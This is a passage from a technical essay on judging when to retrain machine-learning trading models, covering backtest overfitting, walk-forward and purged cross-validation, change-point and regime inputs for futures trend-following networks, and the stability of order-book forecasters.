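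Thousands of splits also cannot make up for a lack of crises. The 16 yearly blocks from 2006 to 2021 can be divided into halves in 12,870 ways, but every split rearranges the same two crises, 2008 and 2020. In 53% of splits, the two years land in opposite halves, so the procedure selects a rule using one crisis and tests it on the other. In the remaining splits, one half contains no crisis. Kinds of change that are absent from the sample have no effect on PBO.

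There is little evidence that a low PBO leads to better live results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) used a similar estimate to reject overfitted trading agents, and the less overfitted agents earned more in the test that followed. But that test lasted less than two months, far too short to establish a difference in skill.

### 888 algorithms after their backtests

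*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 trading algorithms written by members of the public on Quantopian, a website for writing and testing them. It compared each algorithm's backtest performance with its performance on at least six months of market data from after the algorithm was finished. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16.

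Part of this weakness comes from the short test. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even a backtest that revealed every true ratio exactly would explain only 11% of the variation in the measured ratios, and the observed figure is still much lower.

Wiecki and colleagues also had data on how many backtests each author had run, which few studies have. The more backtests an author had run, the further later performance fell short of the simulated result. Selection from many trials would produce this pattern, but authors may also run more backtests on ideas that were weak to begin with. Volatility and the largest past loss predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model combining many backtest features explained 17% of the variation in later results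 on held-out algorithms.

Professionals' backtests have also overstated live performance. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a later study of 215 strategies that investment banks developed and sold to clients. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live use, and the fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Some of the fall may come from real changes in the market, as in McLean and Pontiff's data on published predictors. Neither study tested retraining rules, but a retraining trigger with a detector, a window and a threshold adds the same kind of complexity.

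### Walk-forward tests and overlapping labels

A walk-forward test imitates what the model's owner would have done at the time. The model trains on 2001–2005 and forecasts 2006, then trains again and forecasts 2007, and so on. To test a trigger, the simulation runs day by day and refits the model whenever the trigger fires, using only data available on that day.

When labels span several days, those near the end of the training data can include returns from the test period. For example, if the model forecasts 20-day returns and the test starts on day 1,001, the label for day 990 includes returns up to day 1,010. Purging prevents this overlap by removing the last 20 or so training days. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) builds such a gap into every step of its walk-forward test, partly because open positions can also carry over from one period to the next. It then requires a majority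 of the test periods to pass and rejects the strategy if any single period is catastrophic. A simulated retraining trigger must also use each forecast's error only after it would have been known.

Walk-forward testing removes selection bias only if the owner chooses the rule before the test period. Nikolopoulos simulated searches among worthless strategies, picking the one with the largest absolute t-statistic on early data and scoring it on later data. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 1,000, the winner's average absolute t-statistic rose from 0.81 to 3.48 on the early data. On the later data it stayed near 0.80, the average expected by luck for a single strategy. But an owner who runs all 180 rules through a walk-forward test and picks the best has used the whole test for selection. The owner then needs a second split, for example choosing the rule on results up to 2015 and scoring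 only that rule on results from 2016 onward.

Even this split is imperfect because, as Bailey and colleagues point out, an experienced researcher already knows what happened in the held-out years and may design the strategy accordingly. For example, researchers who choose a retraining threshold today know what happened in 2020 and can't set that knowledge aside.

The opposite error, in which a useful trigger fails a sound test, is also likely. Nikolopoulos simulated a real signal that was active only after large price moves, and tested it on about 1,000 later days. The strongest version of the signal passed every time when a move of one standard deviation activated it, but only 6.5% of the time when it took a move of three standard deviations. A trigger that helps only after rare breaks has the same problem, so a failed test is weak evidence against it.

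Simulated markets can show how far a trigger might beat the baseline schedule by luck. Nikolopoulos runs the complete process, including tuning and selection, on artificial returns that contain no predictability, and rejects any process that still appears to forecast well. For retraining, the owner could instead simulate markets with a weak but constant predictive relationship, run all the rules on each, and record the best trigger's lead over the baseline schedule. If the lead on real data is no larger than in these simulations, the history contains no good evidence for the trigger.

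The artificial returns should have realistic swings in volatility. In one of Nikolopoulos's cases, a deep-learning model with a fixed threshold traded an S&P 500 fund on 69% of calm days and 89% of volatile ones. On simulated returns with no signal, the rate still rose from 69% on calm days to 79% on volatile ones. A retraining trigger with a fixed threshold could easily fire more often in volatile periods too, even when the returns contain no signal.

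### Training on the future

Walk-forward testing yields only one simulated history, whereas combinatorial purged cross-validation, which López de Prado introduced in 2018, produces several. This method divides the data into groups of consecutive dates, trains on some groups and tests on the others, and repeats this for every combination of test groups. With six groups, two of them used for testing each time, there are 15 combinations. Each group is tested five times, so the results form five complete histories.

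Training data can now come after the test data as well as before. Purging removes training examples whose labels overlap with test labels on either side. An embargo also drops training examples from some days after each test group, because their inputs, such as the past month's return, still contain returns from the test period.

A large number of histories can provide less evidence than it suggests. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) split its data into ten groups and tested on eight at a time, which gave 45 combinations and 36 histories. All 36 cover the same dates, so they include the same crises, and each model trained on only about 3.5 years of data.

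In simulated markets, Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) found that the combinatorial method was the best at limiting overfitting, with a lower PBO and better deflated Sharpe ratios than walk-forward testing. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) cites this result but describes walk-forward testing as the industry standard for realistic simulation. The simulated market switched among recurring regimes, so data from after the test period were a fair guide to data from before it. That favours a method that mixes the two, but a pattern that traders have competed away may never come back.

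Mixing past and future data can also hide a model's decay. Suppose a relationship changes at the start of 2015. A walk-forward model trained up to 2014 would forecast 2015 badly, and its losses would show the value of a prompt refit. A cross-validated model tested on 2015 may have already learned the new relationship from 2016–2020 data, so its losses would not show how badly an out-of-date live model would forecast. Nikolopoulos reports a related problem in volatility forecasting, where random cross-validation can improve measured performance even when there is nothing to predict.

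This objection rules out the method for choosing when to retrain. A model trained on data from both sides of the test period has no defined age, so the method can't compare a one-month-old model with a one-year-old one. The method is still useful for choosing settings that should hold across regimes, such as the number of layers. The retraining rule needs a walk-forward test, and the owner can compute PBO from the results.

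### Comparing the new model with the old

Once a rule has produced a new model, the owner must decide whether to use it. The fairest comparison runs both models on the same dates, none of which either model trained on, and takes the difference between their losses each day. Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = (average of old loss − new loss) ÷ (standard error of that average).

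A large positive value favours the new model. As in the ATOMS tournament, comparing losses on the same dates removes most of the shared noise. Suppose the old model's daily loss averages 1.000 and the new one's 0.995, each with a standard deviation of 1, over 250 days. Treating the two sets of losses as unrelated would give a t-statistic of 0.06. If the losses have a correlation of 0.999, which is realistic when both forecasts are small compared with the returns, the paired t-statistic is 1.77.

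That statistic is just above the one-sided 5% critical value of 1.645, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Nikolopoulos notes that t-tests which allow for correlation over time reject the null hypothesis too often on samples of about a year. With 20-day forecasts, the standard error must also allow for the overlap between consecutive losses. An owner who repeats the test every day until the new model wins will also get many false positives.

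The comparison also leaves less data for training, because the new model can't train on the dates used to test it. If the owner withholds the latest three months, the model misses the data that may matter most after a change. The owner can refit the winning model on all the data afterwards, but the deployed model will then differ slightly from the tested one.

The random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples, adds a separate source of luck. Suppose networks trained on newer data have an average information coefficient of 0.022, those trained on older data have 0.020, and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.003 in both groups. A single new network would then do worse than a single old one 32% of the time, even though the newer data are better on those dates. With ten seeds for each, the difference between the averages has a standard error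 of 0.0013, and with 20 it is 0.0009. More seeds don't reduce the luck that comes from the market, because every network is tested on the same dates. The owner should therefore average the forecasts across seeds within each group, then run the paired test on the two averages.

As a control, the owner can refit the old model on its original data with new random seeds and measure how much the results vary. If the new model's gain is within that range, there is no good evidence that the newer data helped. The owner should average results across seeds or fix the seeds in advance, because picking the best of ten seeds for each of 180 rules would make 1,800 trials.

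A single paired comparison tests only one replacement. To test a policy of yearly retraining, the owner can simulate it over past data and, at each refit, score both the new model and the one it replaced over the following year. Ten refits give ten differences, and their average estimates how much yearly retraining improved the score. Ten is a small sample, but the estimate uses no detector or threshold that the owner could have tuned to 2008 and 2020.

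## Futures trend-following: telling the network about a regime change

The owner can give a detector's signal to the network as an extra input instead of using it to trigger a refit. The network then learns in training how to trade after a change, so the owner doesn't have to fit, check or deploy a new model when the next change comes.

Suppose price trends tend to continue in calm markets and reverse in turbulent ones. For a network that receives only the trend, every switch between the two is a concept shift. If the network also receives a measure of turbulence, the relationship between its inputs and later returns stays the same, and only the inputs shift. Adding this measure helps only if the training data contain enough of both conditions.

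### A recurrent network that sets positions

Trend-followers buy what has been rising and sell short what has been falling. They mostly trade futures, contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now, because futures make it as easy to bet on a fall as on a rise. Under a standard rule, they buy each contract if its price rose over the past year and sell it short if it fell. The rule loses money when a trend reverses, because the past year's return can keep its old sign for months afterward.

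*Slow Momentum with Fast Reversion* (Wood, Roberts and Zohren, 2021) replaced this rule with a neural network and tested it on 50 futures contracts for commodities, share indices, bonds and currencies. Each day the network chooses a position in each contract, from −1 (fully short) to 1 (fully long). Dividing the position by the contract's recent volatility gives every contract a similar share of the risk.

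The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that processes a sequence one day at a time and carries a memory forward. Its inputs are returns over the past day, month, quarter, half-year and year, plus three measures of the gap between a fast and a slow moving average. Training maximises the yearly Sharpe ratio of the network's positions, computed over many contracts and days at once, rather than minimising forecast error. The network outputs these positions directly, without forecasting returns.

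Wood and colleagues fully retrained the network every five years on an expanding window, searching again for the best settings each time. They first trained it on data from 1990–1995 and tested its trading on 1995–2000. By the end of each test window the parameters were five years old, but they recalculated the change-point inputs every day.

### Severity and location

The change-point module uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. A process's kernel sets how strongly the values on two dates are correlated, based on the time between them. For each contract, the module takes the last l daily returns, rescales them to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and fits two processes. The first has one kernel throughout, while the second changes from one kernel to another around a date c, which the fit also estimates. The change can be in volatility or in how long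 price moves persist.

If D is the improvement in log likelihood from allowing the change, the module passes two numbers to the network:

severity = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

location = (c − start of the window) / l.

A location of 0 is the start of the window and 1 is today, so in a 21-day window, 0.76 means about five days ago. For S&P 500 futures in the first quarter of 2020, D was 40.1, which gives a severity of almost exactly 1, and the changepoint c coincided with the pandemic crash.

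Severity is not the probability of a change, since it is 0.5 rather than 0 when the second process fits no better than the first. The second process also has four extra parameters, which by standard theory would improve the log likelihood by about 2 on average even if nothing had changed. An improvement of 2 gives a severity of 0.88. This does little harm here because the network learns which values matter, but if severity were used to trigger retraining, somebody would have to choose the threshold.

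The module uses only a contract's own returns. It can detect that they behave differently, but not whether trends still predict what comes next.

### Results from 1995 to 2020

The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios before trading costs, averaged over the five-year test windows.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Hold every contract long | 0.44 |
| Moving-average rule | 0.77 |
| Past-year rule | 0.94 |
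| Network, no module | 1.62 |
| Network, 10-day look-back | 1.77 |
| Network, 21-day look-back | 2.04 |
| Network, 63-day look-back | 2.08 |
| Network, 126-day look-back | 1.75 |
| Network, 252-day look-back | 1.45 |
| Network, look-back chosen at each refit | 2.16 |

The module raised the Sharpe ratio by a third, from 1.62 to 2.16. Wood and colleagues chose each look-back on validation data from before the test window, so the last row doesn't reflect a look-back picked after seeing the test results. The gain of 0.54 is also large relative to chance variation in returns. Over 25 years, a yearly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.2, and so does the difference between the two strategies' ratios if their returns have a correlation of 0.5.

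The length of the look-back matters a lot, though. With a 252-day look-back, the network did worse than with no module. The module allows only one change per window, and Wood and colleagues suggest that a long window puts too much weight on large changes far in the past.

In 2015–2020, when trend-following did poorly, the 21-day module raised the Sharpe ratio by 70% on average over five repeats of the experiment. *Trading with the Momentum Transformer* (2021), a follow-up from the same group, reports Sharpe ratios for those years of 0.82 for the LSTM without the module and 0.24 for the past-year rule. A 70% gain on 0.82 would add 0.57. A Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.45, so the evidence is weakest for the period in which the module seemed to help most.

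Trading costs are a more serious problem. Part of the network's profit comes from flipping positions quickly to exploit short reversals. Wood and colleagues found that its advantage over the simple rules disappeared once costs exceeded about two basis points per trade. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues, 2026) puts typical futures costs at one basis point or less, so the advantage could survive in liquid contracts but probably not in lumber or oats.

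### Attention to similar past episodes

The Momentum Transformer adds attention to the LSTM. Attention compares the current day with each earlier day in a sequence of about a year, then takes an average weighted towards the most relevant days. The follow-up paper tested the model with and without change-point inputs, again without deducting trading costs.

| Period | Without change-point inputs | With them |
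|---|---|---|
| 1995–2020 | 2.54 | 2.62 |
| 2015–2020 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| January to mid-October 2020 | 1.22 | 2.47 |

Over the whole sample the inputs added only 3%, compared with 33% for the plain LSTM. The gain was likely small because attention already detects many of the turning points, since the largest attention weights in the paper's examples tend to fall on them. The doubling in 2020 is weak evidence of a real improvement, because a yearly Sharpe ratio estimated over less than ten months has a standard error of about 1.1.

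Wood, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Few-Shot Learning Patterns in Financial Time-Series for Trend-Following Strategies*, extended attention from a contract's own past to episodes from other markets. "Few-shot" learning means adapting to a new situation from a handful of examples. Their network, X-Trend, works as follows:

1. Cut each market's history into regimes wherever the Gaussian-process module finds a strong enough change.
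2. Draw 10 to 30 of these episodes at random from all markets, using only episodes from before the trading date.
3. Compare the current market's recent behaviour with each episode, and give similar episodes more weight.
4. Pass the weighted average of the episodes, including the returns that followed, to the LSTM that sets the position.

When natural gas began a steep fall in 2022, for example, the network gave the largest weight to an earlier fall in another commodity. The parameters stay fixed between refits, and Wood and colleagues again refitted them only every five years.

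For 2018–2023, the reported Sharpe ratio before costs is 2.70 for X-Trend and 2.27 for a similar network without past episodes. But 2.70 is the best of 27 versions of X-Trend, which average 2.40. The three versions of the network without past episodes, each trained with a different loss function, average 2.32. The average gain is therefore about 0.08, far too small to separate from luck in five years of data.

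Cutting history at change points helped somewhat. In the 12 settings that allow a direct comparison, episodes cut this way averaged 2.45, against 2.35 for episodes of fixed length.

### Tests after 2020

Later work by the same group moved away from explicit detection. Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2026), in *DeePM*, call detection reactive and instead train the network to do well in its worst historical periods. They split the training data into short windows, compute the Sharpe ratio in each, and add a term to the loss based on

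−τ × ln(average of e^(−Sharpe/τ) across windows).

With τ = 0.2, two windows with ratios of 1 and −1 give −0.86, although their plain average is 0. Improving the bad window therefore raises the result more than improving the good one by the same amount.

The test used 50 futures and realistic trading costs, with full retraining every five years. The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios after costs.

| Strategy | 2010–2025 | 2020–2025 |
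|---|---|---|
| Hold every contract long | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Past-year rule | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Momentum Transformer | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| DeePM | 0.93 | 0.79 |

After costs, the Momentum Transformer did no better than the past-year rule in 2020–2025. DeePM's Sharpe ratio was about twice as high, but with only six years of data, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.4. DeePM also shares information across markets differently, so the worst-window term may not explain the whole gap. Removing only that term lowered DeePM's 2010–2025 ratio from 0.93 to 0.68, which is better evidence that it helped.

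No strategy in that comparison used change-point inputs, so it doesn't show whether using them would have earned enough to cover the trading costs after 2020. Detection is reactive, since any detector needs some days of new data, but retraining needs far more.

Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues compared 16 network designs on futures before costs. The plain LSTM's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.78 in 2010–2014 to 1.60 in 2015–2019 and 1.07 in 2020–2024. The best design, an LSTM with a layer that weights its inputs, fell from 2.70 in the first period to 1.88 in the last. The plain LSTM's 1.60 is nearly double the 0.82 that the Momentum Transformer paper reports for almost the same years. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues used a somewhat different set of contracts and averaged the positions of ten training runs, among other changes. Such choices can evidently affect results as much as adding a change-point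 module.

Trend-followers then had a bad first half of 2025. *Why a Trumpian world could be good for trend*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes April, when US tariffs and their reversal sent markets down and up again, as one of the sector's worst months in memory. *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget* (Mannix, 2025) reports that the second half was much better. Results in 2026 were also mixed. *Battle of the Trend Following Indexes* (Aussie Turtles, 2026) reports that one of the main industry indexes lost 1.2% in October, the first losing month since July. Swings this short end before a yearly refit could respond, but a 21-day module could at least register the change in time.

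### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is another way to produce a regime input. It assumes that the market is always in one of a few regimes, which nobody observes directly, and that each regime has its own distribution of returns. A transition matrix gives the probability of moving from each regime to each other one overnight. Suppose there are two regimes, with average returns of zero and these properties:

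| Regime today | Daily volatility | Calm tomorrow | Turbulent tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Turbulent | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Last night the model put the probability of turbulence at 10%. Before today's return arrives, the transition matrix changes this to 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.3%. The market then falls 2.5%. With normal distributions, such a return has a density of 0.097 in the turbulent regime and 0.0175 in the calm one. Bayes' rule gives

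(0.113 × 0.097) / (0.113 × 0.097 + 0.887 × 0.0175) = 41%.

This is the filtered probability, which uses only data up to today. A second fall of 2.5% tomorrow would raise it to 79%, and a day with no price change would lower it to 21%.

### Filtered and smoothed probabilities

Once later returns are known, the model can also recalculate the probability that today was turbulent, which is then called a smoothed probability. It is 77% if the market falls 2.5% again tomorrow and 23% if prices don't move. In both cases, the probability available to the trader today is 41%.

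A backtest that feeds smoothed probabilities to the network therefore gives it information about tomorrow's return. No one could have traded on those probabilities, even though they make the regimes look clean and the strategy seem to leave the market just before trouble. Smoothed probabilities are fine for describing history, but the network needs filtered ones in both training and testing. If it trains on smoothed probabilities, it will learn to rely on a precision that it won't have in live use.

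A filtered probability for 2008 still leaks future information if the owner estimates the volatilities and the transition matrix on data up to 2025. The owner should fit the regime model only on past data at each step, as with the network. A refit can also swap the regimes' numbers, which would reverse the meaning of the network's input, so it is safer to number them in order of volatility.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

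*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) assumes that each change brings new parameters unrelated to the old ones, whereas a hidden Markov model keeps returning to the same few regimes. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last change. It uses only data already observed, while most earlier Bayesian methods divided up a complete history in retrospect.

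The hazard rate H is the probability of a change at each step, before looking at the data. For every possible run length, the method calculates how likely the new return is, given only the returns in that run. It multiplies the run length's probability by this likelihood, then assigns a share H of the result to a run length of zero and the rest to a run length one day longer. Finally, it rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

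For daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, Adams and MacKay set the hazard rate H to 1/250, or about one change in volatility a year. Suppose a return is 50 times more likely if a new run has just begun than if a long calm run is continuing. The probability that a new run has just begun then rises from 0.4% to about 17%, and a second such return raises it to about 91%. With H at 1/25, the first return alone would raise it to 68%. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a higher hazard rate makes the detector more sensitive but also causes more false alarms.

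A hidden Markov probability would indicate to the network which known regime the market resembles, and a run length would indicate how long the current regime has lasted. The run length could also help the network's owner choose a training window.

### Old regimes and new relationships

One clear advantage of a regime input over a retraining trigger is the number of examples available. A trigger's backtest may contain only two crises, but a network trained on 50 markets over decades can learn its response from many reversals.

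The approach fails when the new relationship is absent from the training data. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) compares simple trend signals before and after 2009. The annual Sharpe ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.12 for the fastest signal and from 0.70 to 0.40 for the slowest. The first drop is about two standard errors and the second less than one. Trend profits almost vanished in share indices and currencies but held up in bonds and commodities.

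Even with a perfect change-point signal, a network fitted before 2009 could have traded fast trends too heavily, because fast trends had been profitable in most of its training examples. Only later data could correct this, and an expanding training window adds it slowly. Of the 25 years in a 1990–2014 training set, six come from the new period.

Testing on markets left out of training gives a rough idea of how much past episodes can help in new conditions. Wood and colleagues trained X-Trend on 30 contracts and traded 20 others. In 2018–2023, its best version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.47 before costs, compared with 0.14 for the same network without past episodes. Networks trained on all 50 contracts had much higher ratios, above 2, although the simple rules also did worse on these 20 markets.

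The change-point and few-shot studies refitted every five years, with and without the extra inputs, so they can't show whether more frequent refits would have brought the same gain. A direct test would train the network with and without the module and refit each version yearly and every five years. If yearly refits removed most of the module's benefit, the module would mainly be compensating for outdated parameters. If the benefit stayed the same, the owner would have good reason to use both the module and yearly refits.

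## Order-book forecasting: a network that stayed accurate without retraining

The trend-following networks went five years between refits, but those studies did not measure how much accuracy the networks lost as their parameters aged. Sirignano and Cont (2018), in *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*, measured this for much faster forecasts. Their network predicted price moves that come about two seconds apart, and it was about as accurate 19 months after training as in the first three months.

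### Predicting the next price move

A limit order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell a stock on an exchange, with the price and number of shares for each. Suppose the highest price any buyer offers (the best bid) is $79.99 and the lowest price any seller will accept (the best ask) is $80.00. The one-cent gap is the spread, and the midpoint, $79.995, is the mid-price. If buyers take every share on sale at $80.00, the best ask rises to $80.01 and the mid-price rises too. Traders can change a busy stock's book millions of times a day.

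Sirignano and Cont used the order books of about 1,000 NASDAQ stocks. Their network predicts whether the next change in the mid-price will be up or down, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Like the trend-following networks, it is an LSTM, and it has three recurrent layers of 50 or 150 units each. Its input is the state of the book at each price change, and it retains information about earlier states.

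They trained one network per stock and a "universal" network on the pooled data of about 500 stocks, without adjusting for differences in price, volatility or trading volume. The training data ran from January 2014 to May 2015, and the main test covered the next three months. For most stocks, the single-stock networks were 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate than single-stock linear models. The universal network was even more accurate, especially on stocks with little data of their own.

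Sirignano and Cont also trained a universal network on 464 stocks and tested it on 25 others. It beat the networks trained specifically on those stocks in all 25 cases, by 1.45 points on average, and was only 0.15 points less accurate than a universal network trained on all 489. Training on many stocks can also reduce the need to retrain, because conditions that are new for one stock may be familiar from another. For example, Sirignano and Cont suggest that data from a flash crash, a sudden collapse in price, could help a network predict how a different asset would react to a similar rush of orders.

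### Nineteen months without retraining

Sirignano and Cont tested the same universal network, without retraining it, on 500 stocks outside its training data, first in June–August 2015 and then in January–March 2017. The spread of accuracy across stocks looked much the same in both periods. They report these results only as histograms, so a small drop in accuracy might not be visible. Accuracy could also have dipped between the two periods, which they didn't test.

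Retraining might still have improved the network's accuracy, even though accuracy stayed stable without it. Sirignano and Cont did not fit a network on newer data for comparison.

A second test compared training windows of different lengths, all ending just before the test month, August 2015. The table shows how much less accurate the network was, on average across 50 stocks, when trained on shorter windows instead of the full 19 months.

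| Training window | Accuracy relative to 19 months (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 month | −7.2 |
| 3 months | −3.7 |
| 6 months | −1.6 |

Training on the 19-month window gave the most accurate forecasts for every stock. Sirignano and Cont conclude that forecasters should "use all available data, rather than an arbitrarily chosen time window". This is strong evidence against short windows for this task. However, the longest window included the recent months as well as the old ones, so the test shows only that the benefit of more data outweighed any harm from its age. Comparing a model trained on six months from early 2014 with one trained on the latest six months would have isolated the effect of age.

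Judging by the same table, the frozen network could have gained from a refit on all history. Extending the window from 6 to 19 months added about one point of accuracy per doubling of the data. By the end of 2016, an expanding window would have held 36 months of data instead of the original 17. A refit might therefore have added up to a point even if the market had not changed, though probably less, because each doubling helped less than the one before.

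Sirignano and Cont do not claim that the data themselves are stationary. Trading volume, volatility and the typical shape of the order book can all change while a given book still implies the same odds for the next price move. This is covariate shift without concept shift, and a network can handle it without retraining if its training data cover the new conditions.

### Why this relationship might last

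The way an order book works explains some of the stability. The mid-price usually moves when the queue of orders at the best bid or the best ask runs out. In a simple model, both queues grow and shrink at random, independently and equally fast. The probability that the ask queue runs out first, which moves the price up, is then

P(up) = (2/π) × arctan(bid queue ÷ ask queue).

Equal queues give a 50% chance that the next price move is up, and a bid queue three times as long as the ask queue gives 80%. The formula doesn't include the stock's price, its volatility or the speed of trading. If trading becomes twice as fast, the next move comes sooner, but the chance that it is up stays the same.

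Real order flow is more complicated, and the network was more accurate when given a longer history of price changes, up to about two hours. But it had learned a similar relationship, in which a larger queue at the best ask makes a fall more likely. Monthly returns have no comparable mechanism. They depend on company news, interest rates and the return investors demand for bearing risk, and their effects can change from one decade to the next.

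An order-book network also gets far more data than a monthly forecaster. A stock whose price changes every 1.7 seconds produces about 14,000 examples in a trading day, while a monthly forecaster gets 12 a year. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 65% to 64% would take about 14,000 independent predictions, using a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. That is one day of data for one stock, or perhaps several days, since neighbouring predictions are not independent. The owner of an order-book network can therefore leave it unchanged and monitor its errors, which would be far too slow for a monthly forecaster.

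Relationships in high-frequency data are not always stable, though. Intraday models in the Jane Street competition improved with regular updates, as the next section describes.

### Accuracy is not profit

A correct forecast of the next move may earn nothing. Suppose a trader buys at the best ask of $80.00 and both the bid and the ask then rise by one cent. The trader can sell at the new best bid, also $80.00, and only breaks even before fees. If forecasts are right 65% of the time, the mid-price moves in the trader's favour by 0.3 cents on average, but the spread costs one cent.

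Traders compete away patterns they can profit from but have less reason to trade on one too small to cover the spread, which may also help explain why the network stayed accurate. Lucchese, Pakkanen and Veraart (2022), in *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets*, found that NASDAQ returns were predictable over horizons from a few milliseconds to nearly half a second. They suggest that this predictability might not support a trading strategy by itself but could help market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, adjust their quotes. *Deep limit order book forecasting* likewise found that strong forecasts of NASDAQ prices do not necessarily give usable trading signals.

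### Tests on other stocks and venues

None of the later studies discussed here left a price forecaster unchanged for as long as 19 months. *DeepLOB* (2018) reported steady accuracy on London stocks, but its test lasted only three months.

Pooling stocks has helped less consistently than the original result suggested. Lucchese and colleagues tested ten stocks at nine horizons. Networks trained on a single stock beat an uninformed benchmark in 43 of 90 cases, while networks trained on five of the stocks together did so in only 24. Ten of those 24 were for stocks outside the training data, so some patterns carried over. But five stocks are a much smaller pool than 500, and each network trained on at most four weeks of data.

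*Painting the market* (2025) found that models trained only on Google or only on Intel shares generalised poorly to other stocks. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (Acero, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In simulated order books, the variety of market conditions in the training data determined how well a network handled unfamiliar markets, not the amount of data. If this holds for real markets, a network trained on one year of data from 500 different stocks would generalise better than one trained on several years of data from a single calm stock.

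Some researchers still refit on short windows. *Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model* (2024) evaluated a network every day of 2022, each time training it on the previous 20 days. That is about one month of trading, the window that did worst in Sirignano and Cont's comparison. This design keeps the model current, but it can't show whether a model retrained less often would have been less accurate.

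### Volatile markets

Accuracy can also fall because the market has become harder to predict, in which case retraining may not restore it. Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023), in *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction*, trained 15 network designs separately on data from July 2021 and from the more volatile February 2022. They scored each network by F1, which penalises both missed moves and false signals. Thirteen of the 15 did worse in February, and the average fell from 57.6% to 55.8%. Every network was newly trained, so a two-point drop in a frozen network that month would not have been good evidence that it was out of date.

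Berti and Kasneci (2025), in *TLOB*, report a larger long-term decline in the predictability of stock prices, of 6.68 F1 points. This is evidence against assuming order-book accuracy stays constant, though lower predictability would affect new networks as well as old ones.

In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 2024 data from more than 9,000 US stocks to generate realistic sequences of orders, then tested it without retraining on the volatile first nine months of 2025. The gap between the simulated and real distributions stayed stable over that period, and the network's accuracy in predicting orders fell only moderately in Japan and China. But a network can generate realistic orders without forecasting prices accurately. The network also received 1,024 recent real orders before each simulation, so it could respond to new conditions through its inputs.

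### A frozen network against refitted rivals

The most direct recent test, on Bitcoin, is *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting* (Shabashev, 2026). Shabashev trained a network on data from two exchanges to predict the next order, then fine-tuned it on data from 3–5 October 2026 to forecast price changes. The network stayed unchanged for the next 12 days. The strongest competing model, a set of boosted decision trees, was refitted for each test on data from the preceding days. The table shows the correlation between forecast and actual price changes for the network minus that for the trees.

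| Test date | Next 0.2 seconds | Next 0.5 seconds | Next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 0.054 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 8 October | 0.049 | 0.103 | 0.122 |
| 11 October | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| 14 October | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.097 |
| 17 October | 0.103 | 0.128 | 0.119 |

All 15 differences were statistically significant. The network's lead was larger on the last date than on the first at every horizon, whereas it should have shrunk if the network had decayed quickly. Its volatility forecasts were less reliable. Shabashev compared them with GARCH, a standard volatility model that was also refitted each time. Over the two shortest horizons, the network beat GARCH on the first four dates but only tied with it on the last.

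The test was short, covering twelve days and one asset, and it used a different type of model as an imperfect substitute for a refitted copy of the same network. Shabashev reports that preliminary refits on newer data brought no improvement but leaves a full comparison to future work. As with the stocks, the forecasts were not directly profitable, because the predicted moves were under one basis point and trading costs were about two.

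Shabashev also tested the effect of the data's age separately from the effect of its amount, which Sirignano and Cont's comparison of windows did not do. One pair of networks trained on equal amounts of order data, with end dates 15 days apart. Another pair trained on data with the same end date, but one network had 3.9 times as much. All the networks were then fine-tuned in the same way on recent prices.

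| Change in the order data | Reduction in error when predicting the next order (log loss) | Gain in correlation for the 0.2-second price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days newer | 0.54 | 0.005 |
| 3.9 times as much | 0.16 | 0.012 |

Newer data helped most with predicting orders, and more data with predicting prices. This would make sense if the pattern of orders changes quickly but its relationship to the next price move is fairly stable. Both gains in the price forecast were consistent across random seeds, as each of the three fine-tuning runs with newer or more data beat all three runs without it. But the evidence is thin, because each comparison used only one pair of pretrained networks. Fine-tuning on recent prices may also have hidden some of the harm from older order data.

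## Daily and weekly updates in the Jane Street and Numerai competitions

Sirignano and Cont did not compare their frozen order-book network with a copy that kept learning. Two public forecasting competitions come closer to that comparison because entrants receive new market outcomes during the competition and can choose whether to train on them. Jane Street ran one on intraday data, and the hedge fund Numerai runs the other continuously on weekly stock data.

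### Jane Street's six-month test

Jane Street opened its competition in 2024 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The data came from the firm's own trading systems. The firm explains in its introduction on Kaggle, *Jane Street Real-Time Market Data Forecasting*, that it anonymised and lightly obfuscated the data, so entrants did not know which instruments the data covered or what the inputs meant. *ARTEMIS* (2026), which uses the same data, describes 79 numerical inputs for each instrument and time, some of them missing. Entrants had to predict one of nine anonymised market responses.

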